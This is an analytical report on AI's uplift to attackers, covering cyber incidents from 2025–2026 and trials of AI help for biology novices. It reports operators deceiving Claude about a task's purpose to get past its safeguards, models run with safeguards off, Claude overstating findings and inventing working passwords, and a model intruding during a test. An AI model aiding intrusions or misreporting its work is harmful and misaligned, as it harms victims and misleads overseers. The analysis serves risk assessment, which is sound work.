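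### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* appeared on 1 December, the same day as AISI's results. It told organisations to reassess their cyber risk and warned that analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. KBY Technologies reports that the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks. It was most concerned about organisations that do not meet Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security standard, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. The NCSC also cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and expected defenders could detect such attacks.

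The agency expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. AISI's reporting suggests that they trail the best closed models by four to six months, so they would catch up with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, between March and May. This estimate is rough because a model can catch up in general ability before it catches up in hacking. Once such a model is available, it will no longer be unusual for a model this capable to run with its safeguards disabled, as in AISI's test.

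The NCSC's first priority is for organisations to take systems off the internet if they do not need to be there, and to patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)". It wants them to replace or disconnect old systems that they cannot patch or monitor, and to assume until then that intruders may already be inside. It also asks for stronger logins, tested backups and practice in responding to incidents.

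Some organisations cannot patch within hours, and patching cannot remove a flaw that only the attacker has found. Against agents that do their own research, limiting what they can reach and responding quickly to alerts may matter more than faster patching.

NCSC chief executive Richard Horne had already warned in November of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had seen a surge in vulnerabilities being discovered but no matching rise in vulnerabilities being exploited. Safeguards on the strongest models may be holding attackers back. Attackers may also need time to adopt the tools, and investigators may need more time to notice the attacks.

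## Reported cyberattacks in which AI took part

Incident reports show what attackers have done with AI, while trials and simulated networks show what it could do for them. The reports have no control group, so the best available substitute is to compare each attack with what similar attackers had managed before, including its speed and scale. The results of this comparison vary considerably across four incidents from 2025 and 2026. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, is a separate case because a model acted during a test and was not helping a criminal.

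### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Over ten days, it banned the accounts it found and alerted the authorities and affected organisations.

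People chose the targets and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then searched for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value, while people approved the major steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

That percentage measures AI's share of the labour, not uplift. If people did 10–20% of the work and their time was the only limit, AI would let the same team run five to ten times as many intrusions. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so people had to check its claims. The group also relied mostly on standard security tools that anyone can download, which already automate part of the job.

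State-backed spies broke into companies and ministries long before they had AI agents, so this group could probably have breached a handful of organisations without Claude. Attacking about 30 at once without it would have taken many more people. Anthropic says less experienced groups may now be able to do the same. This case is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic describes the operators as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

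Anthropic names no victims and gives no exact number of break-ins. It says it inferred AI's share of the work from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but it does not show the calculation or estimate how long a human team would have taken. It also does not publish technical traces that outside investigators could use to look for the same group. Disclosing the misuse was awkward for Anthropic, but it also advertised Claude's abilities, which the company argues in the same document make Claude crucial for defence.

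Evidence about less skilled attackers came later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and finds that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one case, extortionists used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic judges uplift by an operation's speed, scale and depth, and says that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. This is an informed judgement by professional investigators, but they had no measured baseline for comparison.

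### PaperCut

PaperCut is software that organisations use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026, its maker published a warning about flaws in versions that customers run on their own servers. Four days later, an attacker who probably speaks Russian began using AI agents to exploit the flaws.

GreyNoise, a security company that runs a worldwide network of sensors to attract and record attacks, had been tracking one of the attacker's internet addresses since early July, so it could follow the campaign in unusual detail.

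| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker starts with an empty workspace |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real organisation, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full administrator control of that organisation's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign starts, reaching 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 PaperCut systems breached |
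| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in, for a total of at least 440 systems |

Those 440 systems belonged to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries, and to others that GreyNoise could not identify. Nearly half the systems were in education, probably because schools and universities make up a large share of PaperCut's customers.

The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, which ran in OpenAI's Codex software but used a model from DeepSeek. The agents developed and tested the exploits, narrowed the list of targets and fixed a bug in their own tools during the campaign. The attacker directed them, and at one point they stopped to ask permission to continue. The attacker also gave them a list of 28 countries to avoid, but according to GreyNoise, 20 of the breached systems were in those countries, including nine in South Africa.

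DeepSeek is known for open-weight models, which people can run privately, so the attacker may have avoided the kind of monitoring that exposed the 2025 espionage campaign. But GreyNoise does not identify the version or say whether the attacker ran it privately or used an online service.

The 26-second figure is weak evidence of AI's role, because once an attacker has working software, an ordinary program can run it against many servers at once. The figure also covers only a short burst. At that pace the campaign would have reached about 1,500 organisations in an hour, but it reached 78.

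The first four hours are better evidence. In that time the attacker went from an empty workspace to a working exploit, a list of targets, a private test network and a first victim. GreyNoise does not estimate how long this would have taken without AI or say how many people were involved, but it would be a lot for even a skilled person to do alone in four hours.

The attacker gained full control of the network at 12 organisations, about 3% of those identified. Gaining control took between 5 and 144 minutes once the attacker started work. GreyNoise says the attacker did not immediately follow up on every break-in, so the agents did not necessarily fail at the other 97%. The success rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many times the attacker tried. In at least one case, a web firewall from the internet company Cloudflare blocked the attack.

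Somebody would probably have attacked PaperCut users even without AI. GreyNoise notes that earlier intrusions through PaperCut had led to extortion. AI may mainly have made the attack happen sooner, by days or perhaps longer. An attack that came a few days earlier could hit a school that planned to install the patch the following weekend.

The attacker's motive is still unclear, but it may have been to sell the access, steal data or demand ransoms. *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, by another security company, Blackpoint Cyber, describes files recovered from a PaperCut campaign in which AI helped manage the operation as well as write code. Blackpoint may have found the same attacker. If not, this use of AI was already more common than GreyNoise's case alone would suggest.

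### The PHP flaws

Patches for PaperCut were available before the attack. In October 2026, attackers began exploiting another set of flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, before there was a patch. The flaws were in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and could let someone without an account run code on a server.

AI's role is clearest on the side of the people trying to fix the problem. Moussouris (2026) writes in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif, working under an OpenAI programme, reported the first flaw on 11 August, that the security firm Wiz followed on 24 August, and that OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault on 18 September. Cross (2026), in *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*, describes the bug as a decade old and reports Wiz's view that frontier models had made it substantially easier to turn into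 a working exploit. It is hard to put three reports of such an old fault within six weeks down to coincidence. The teams may have picked up hints from one another, but better AI is a likely part of the explanation.

PHP's maintainers released the patches on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. Amazon, which can see attacks on many servers through its cloud business, had already recorded attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) puts the number of attempts in the millions, but *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the attackers had "limited success".

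At least one group broke into its targets. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) attributes the attack to a suspected China-linked actor using an "AI-assisted" exploit. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) counts 24 compromised firewalls and says the exploits hit targets in four countries. The counts of 25 servers and 24 firewalls may cover slightly different sets of machines. There were far fewer known victims than attempts.

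"AI-assisted" could mean that the attackers used AI, or only that they used an exploit somebody else had developed with AI's help. The leak of the flaws' official identifiers on 20 October cannot have prompted the attempts on 17 October. Those attackers may have found the flaws themselves or heard about them from someone who knew.

AI makes even a vague rumour of a software flaw more useful. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, said one of the researchers had told him that a PHP bug was coming. That night, Lorenc's team used a frontier model to find the same flaws. His team were experts who knew roughly where to look, so a beginner might have found nothing, but a skilled attacker with the same hint could presumably have found the flaws too.

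The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, said its team had found no working public exploit when Chainguard released a fix before the agreed time. This is consistent with Amazon's observation, because attackers can keep an exploit private and many attempts fail.

Without AI, researchers might not have reported these flaws in 2026, and the rush of attacks that autumn would then probably not have happened. But the attackers themselves may not have needed AI. The mass attempts after 21 October were to be expected once the patch for a serious flaw in such widely used software was public. The earlier attempts are more suspicious, but the public evidence does not show what tools those attackers used.

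### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The next day, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported a warning from the commentator Eric Schiffer that the theft signalled a wave of AI hacking, although Binance had not yet explained how the thieves got in. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, later said that AI was making hacking "so much easier", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026).

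The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies it. The passages of the FBI's alert that appear in Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* and Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) cover who took the money and where it was going, and do not mention AI.

Binance published its own initial account on 3 November. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story in The Korea Times, describes the main events. In June, an employee downloaded a program the attackers had tampered with. In September, a second employee downloaded malicious code after an interview for a fake job. On 20 October, the attackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two more engineers' computers. Nine days later, they used one of those computers to start the theft, which lasted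 nearly four hours. Binance says it has frozen about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element in the hack was Binance's own AI tool. In his view, the attackers carried out the other steps by familiar means, and "none of it required a model".

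The history of the group that the FBI blames supports Segal. Bloomberg Law's *FBI Says North Korea Actors Stole $308 Million From Crypto's DMM* (2024) reports that the group used a fake recruiter to prepare a theft from a Japanese exchange in 2024. Greig adds that it stole $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The group could therefore already stage fake interviews and carry out very large thefts before the attack on Binance.

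The laundering of the money is another reason not to treat speed as a sign of AI, since an investigator who sees only the timing of an attack cannot easily tell an agent from a script. The analysis company Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with funds moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds, but its co-founder Tom Robinson thought this was probably ordinary automation under human supervision, not an AI agent. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic took a rate of several operations per second as proof that Claude was working autonomously, but it also had stronger evidence in its records of what the operators asked Claude to do.

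Segal's argument has a gap, though, because AI may have made a step easier even if the step did not require it. The attackers could have used a chatbot to write the fake recruiter's messages or to research Binance's staff, and an outside observer would have no way to tell. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers had also destroyed tools and traces as they went. Segal's company sells a system for spotting suspicious activity on video calls, so he has an interest in an account centred on a fake interview, while Zhao has reason to prefer an explanation that does not centre on Binance's own controls. On the evidence so far, Segal's account is better supported than Zhao's.

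Binance has not said what its AI tool was or exactly how the attackers used it. The theft would probably have happened anyway if the tool only saved them time, but the tool may have been decisive if it had access that the compromised computer lacked. Even then, the uplift would be unusual, because the attackers would have gained more from the permissions Binance had given the tool than from any skill of the model's. Refusing requests from known criminals would not prevent this kind of misuse, since a request from a hijacked work computer appears to come from an employee.

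### Which attacks become public

Incident reports are also subject to reporting bias, because some kinds of attack are more likely than others to become public. An AI company can see only its own users' misuse. Anthropic says the cases it published "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. It also found that AI-run operations had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, but that finding is based on people it had caught using Claude, so it cannot show what share of all attackers use AI.

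Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which are more capable than the Claude models in its published cyber cases. It says safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks, and that may well be why it found none. But the finding is also consistent with misuse that Anthropic failed to notice.

Failed attacks are mostly missing from the reports too. A beginner who follows bad advice from a chatbot and gives up creates no incident to investigate. Binance says it detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026, but the public knows far more about the one attack that succeeded. If AI took part in many of the failures, the reported successes make it look more reliable than it is.

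Attacks that nobody notices have the opposite effect. Successful spies usually want to stay hidden, and attackers who use AI only to write code or plan the work may leave no sign of the AI on the victim's network. GreyNoise saw so much of the PaperCut campaign because it was already tracking one of the attacker's addresses. If the attacker had been more careful, investigators might have found the 440 compromised systems without having any reason to suspect AI.

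News value also skews the public record. Suppose 500 groups attack with AI and 500 without it, and ten in each set succeed, so AI has made no difference to the success rate. If investigators publicise eight of the ten successful AI attacks because they are novel, and only two of the other ten, the public record will contain four times as many successful attacks with AI as without.

Counting all known attacks, whether or not anyone suspects AI, avoids this problem. By that measure, AI's effect was still hard to see in the UK in November 2026, because exploitation had not kept pace with the discovery of new flaws. Such counts leave out undetected attacks and can lag behind events. At Binance, more than four months passed between the first computer being compromised and the theft.

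## The Active Site trial of AI help for novices in a biology laboratory

Because there have been so few biological attacks to study, researchers have to rely on trials and tests. The largest trial in a wet lab, a lab where people handle real biological material, took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to teach themselves skills relevant to virology. Very few people completed the core tasks, with or without AI.

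### Eight weeks without a teacher

An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The internet group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Four members of this group later reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including GPT-5 after its release in August. These models ran without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests, so refusals are less likely to explain a weak result here than in RAND's hacking trial.

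No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many already knew some biology. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment, then attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

The five tasks covered general laboratory skills, from measuring very small volumes of liquid to growing cells. Three of them formed a core sequence that modelled producing a virus, using a harmless one. Participants received a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available materials, some of them irrelevant. They had to find their own methods and could try as often as they liked.

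Hong and colleagues preregistered the trial, recording their plan before it began, so they could not choose a more flattering main measure afterwards. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before passing them on. The participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried.

### Four completions with AI, five without

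The main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The ratio of 0.79 means that the success rate was about a fifth lower in the AI group, but two more successes in that group would have raised the ratio to 1.18. If the true success rate without AI was 6.6%, the interval covers rates with AI from about 1.6% to 17%. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. A fivefold increase is much harder to reconcile with the data, because about a third of the AI group would then have been expected to finish.

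The interval is so wide because the tasks were harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the internet group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant about 12% of the AI group finishing. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have meant about 17% finishing.

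Outside forecasters made the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, although they presumably knew the work best. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial was too imprecise to justify a much larger change.

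### Signs of help along the way

Counting only the people who finished all three core tasks leaves out most of the trial's data, so Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions about what effects are plausible. The model estimates that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true value lies in this interval, which is not how a confidence interval can be read. The model gives a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all.

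This is probably the best estimate from the trial, and it suggests a modest benefit. But it is less reliable than the main result, because the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how low completion rates were. Its upper limit of 2.62 matches that of the main result by coincidence, since the two intervals are for different quantities. For the core sequence itself, the model's estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

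Active Site gives these success rates for the separate tasks:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |

The clearest gain was in cell culture, which is keeping cells alive and growing outside the body. A one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit, gave a P value of 0.059. A two-sided test, as used for the hacking results, would give roughly 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 80% against 63%, and the one-sided P value fell to 0.025. Leaving people out after random assignment can bias a comparison, although here the two groups lost almost equal numbers, 13 and 12.

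The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. This calculation by Hong and colleagues includes people who never succeeded, so it avoids the problem with RAND's times, which compared only finishers. The higher success rate, shorter time and fewer attempts together make a real benefit in cell culture likely. Some caution is still needed because cell culture had the strongest result of the five tasks, and the best of five results tends to look somewhat better than it is.

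The AI group may have done better at producing a virus largely because more of them had succeeded at cell culture, which participants had to do first. Among those who passed cell culture, about 26% of the AI group and 21% of the internet group produced a virus. That is a much smaller relative difference than the one between the full groups, where 18% and 12% succeeded.

AI users also got further through the tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps are not independent, though. Anyone who completes the sixth step of a task has also completed the first five, so a few strong participants can put their group ahead at every step. A statistical model that accounts for this gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people advance. The pattern resembles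 the one in RAND's trial, where chatbots helped novices most with the opening questions. The extra progress could matter outside a trial, since someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen.

Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which could mask a benefit.

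### Plans that could not have worked

DNA assembly was the only task on which the AI group did worse, and at first the reason appeared to be a lack of practical lab skill. Participants had to work out a plan at a computer and then carry it out by hand. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group asked for the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, published a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They went back to the participants' notebooks and found that many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%.

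The correction changes the explanation for most of the failures. Of the 44 people who seemed to have failed at the bench, 27 were following a plan that would have failed no matter who carried it out. The other 17 had a workable plan and still did not succeed.

The figure of 41% is an upper estimate of how well the whole group would have done with good plans. People who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and some of the 27 would probably have made practical mistakes even with the right plan. Some wrong plans may have come from participants misreading or ignoring good advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues examined their conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong, especially when the question was badly worded. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models frequently recommended the wrong materials.

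Better advice could have made a considerable difference. Sixty people in the AI group got far enough to ask for materials. If all of them had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, the group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12, a success rate of about 32% compared with 18% for the internet group. This calculation is generous and covers only one task out of three. It still shows how a trial could find no uplift in 2025 and a substantial uplift later, even if novices' manual skills stayed the same.

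The reanalysis is less informative about how the two groups compare, because its figures cover only the AI group. Some of the internet group must have planned badly too. If most did, skill at the bench was a smaller obstacle for everybody, and accurate AI advice could help even more. If few did, the models may have caused some people to make mistakes they would have avoided with a search engine.

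Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and cope better with poor questions. The researchers expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. Their prediction is reasonable, but the biochemist Steph Batalis points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026) that a model which can spot errors planted in a published procedure may not be able to help someone whose own experiment has failed.

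### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Some analysts think it is the main reason AI will not make biological weapons easy to produce. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, and that the difficulty has always been carrying them out. If so, a chatbot that finds the instructions faster solves only a small part of the problem.

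Others think tacit knowledge is a lower barrier than it looks. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They believe that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills, which many thousands of students acquire every year.

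The trial supports them on how quickly people can learn. Its designers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it with neither a teacher nor AI. Very few people completed the whole core sequence, but this is weaker evidence for the other side than it looks, because the reanalysis traced many failures to a stage that required no manual skill. Mak is an author of both the article and the reanalysis, so the two are not independent. The interpretation might depend on her view of tacit knowledge, but the counts from the notebooks do not.

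Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that much of what makes a technical project succeed can be put into words, so a language model can supply it. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can succeed in a difficult technical project. But it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, so it doesn't show how many people try something similar and fail. It also involved chemistry, and living material can go wrong in other ways.

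Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, makes the most developed case for the barrier in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that beginners cannot tell good AI advice from bad. In the DNA assembly task, for example, people took plans to the bench that had no chance of working. But this objection weakens as models make fewer mistakes, because a beginner who cannot check an answer will still do well if it is nearly always right.

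Her other arguments would apply even to a model that made no mistakes. Written instructions leave out details that their writers know without realising it, and a procedure developed in one laboratory has to be adapted to the equipment and conditions of another. She gives the example of a Soviet weapon designed at one institute and produced at a second, where the staff had detailed instructions and samples but production still took five years. Scientists from the first institute had to come and work alongside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years of experiments and testing.

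The Soviet staff were state-backed professionals, so their difficulties are a serious warning against assuming that people who have instructions can carry them out. The comparison is less direct for someone attempting a small project, because the Soviet facility was trying to manufacture a weapon. Its staff also had no adviser available at every hour to suggest what to change. AI might shorten the trial and error, but people would still have to do the experiments.

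AI also does not reliably supply the judgement of an experienced scientist. The company Gamow Labs gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what the laboratory should do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) reports that the best two agents met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. These research decisions were harder than most of what a beginner following an established method would face, and a laboratory's own choice is not always the only good one. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which scientists reported using AI a great deal but getting less help from it in the laboratory.

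Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's final argument is that a biological agent is not yet a weapon. A weapons project has several further stages that each need different skills, and she thinks no individual can have all the necessary knowledge. The trial cannot test this because it supplied the laboratory and materials, let participants attempt tasks separately rather than as one project, and stopped far short of a weapon.

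The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI can help experts to solve problems. They differ mainly over how much expertise an attacker needs, which depends on the kind of attack. Experiments with beginners can settle only part of that question. On that part, the evidence now favours the view that the need for basic laboratory skills is a weak defence. It gives much less reason to think that a beginner with AI could carry out a whole weapons project.

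### The Los Alamos pilot

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons and science laboratory, ran a much smaller trial with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five used only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Each person had two attempts at a common three-day procedure with harmless materials.

On the first attempt, one of the five people without AI and three of the five with it completed all three days. After two attempts, three people without AI and four with it had done so. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* also reports that a final chemical test confirmed the procedure had worked for only two people without AI and three with it.

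With only five people in each group, these results can't establish much. Fisher's exact test gives a P value of about 0.52 for the first attempt, and even four successes against none would only just be statistically significant. Staff also gave hints to anyone who was stuck, which probably helped both groups and may have narrowed the gap between them. The researchers describe the results as consistent with uplift but too few to measure it.

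In early sessions at Los Alamos, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button, an instruction an expert would have ignored at once. The o1 model seemed to solve that problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Wrong or unwieldy advice also got in the way in the larger Active Site trial, which used different tasks and a different model.

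### What a repeat with 2026 models would need

A new trial would first need enough people to detect a plausible effect. If the success rate without AI is again 6.6%, the researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. About 80 people per group would be enough to detect a rise of 15 percentage points. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the original trial, gives a rise of that size as an example of a result that would matter for policy.

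The forecasters expect a far smaller effect. Parry and colleagues report that, after seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. No trial of a practical size could distinguish 7% from 6.6%. But the forecasters answered before the reanalysis appeared, and they might expect more from newer models if they knew how often bad advice had spoiled the plans in 2025.

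The researchers could also get more information from each participant. The Los Alamos team recommends dividing a procedure into independent parts, so that somebody who fails the first can still attempt the second. In the 2025 trial, people who failed at cell culture never reached the virus task, so the researchers could not learn how AI would have helped them with it. A longer trial would show whether the AI group's faster progress eventually leads to more completed work. If the researchers recorded each plan separately from how well the person carried it out, for both groups, they would not have to reconstruct the cause of failure from notebooks a year later.

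Participants would also need more practice with AI. In 2025, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, although this may be the easiest way to ask what has gone wrong. Four hours of training is little compared with the preparation a determined person could do alone. The trial should also include AI agents, as RAND's second hacking study did, because agents could do much of the planning that so many people failed at in the DNA assembly task. The gains from AI are already larger for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

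A third group using the models of mid-2025 would help to show whether any change in the result came from better AI or from users who had become more accustomed to it. METR notes that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place, because most of the costs are fixed, although a third group would still need more participants. Keeping the internet group from using AI may also be harder than in 2025.

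The original trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and expects later trials to take less time because a working method now exists. Benchmarks can provide some evidence between trials. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a set of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data.

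Even a well-run repeat would cover only novices, and trained people might gain more from AI because they already have the manual skills.

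## Biology studies done at a computer

Novices gained far more from AI when they only had to answer biology questions at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues published the main study of this kind, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, eight days after the Active Site paper appeared in February 2026. The researchers were from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, and from SecureBio, Oxford and UC Berkeley. Both studies used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better AI is unlikely to explain the larger gain.

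### Eight sets of tasks

The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them mostly had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did a single long coding task, either with AI or without.

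Everyone could search the web, but people working without AI had to avoid the AI summaries in search results. AI users could ask several models the same question and compare the answers. The tasks included working out why an experiment had failed and programming simulated laboratory equipment. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer with and without AI. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, or by 12 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87. If accuracy without AI was exactly 5%, that range corresponds to 12% to 27% accuracy with AI. The study is therefore good evidence of a substantial gain,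 but not of its exact size.

The same ten people did all the work on six of the eight task sets, so the result may depend on who they were. The participants were beginners in biology, but some had experience testing AI models and writing prompts.

AI users did better on seven of the eight sets. On one coding task they averaged 78%, compared with 17% for people without AI, while on another everyone in both groups scored zero. On the longest task, the AI group scored 53% and the other group 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the key paper for that task, and they suspect, but did not test, that this removed AI's main advantage, finding the right source. If they are right, AI helps novices less when they already have good written guidance. The longest task showed no gain from AI, yet Scale AI says in its own summary of the study that the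 largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks.

### Experts, and models working alone

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four task sets with expert results. The novices scored 28% on a virology troubleshooting test, compared with 22% for experts, and 41% on a test about human pathogens, compared with 31% for experts. Experts did better on molecular biology, scoring 33% to the novices' 25%.

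The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and had to work without AI, whereas novices could take up to 90 minutes on these tests. The comparison shows that a novice with AI and more time can answer some questions that an expert gets wrong, but not how the two would compare if both had AI and the same amount of time.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, almost twice the score of novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, models alone scored 61% and novices using them scored 42%.

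The participants' notes suggest why. About 83% of AI users tried to check what a model told them, and about half wrote that they were unsure which model to believe. Checking is sensible, but a beginner may reject a correct answer or believe the wrong model when two disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

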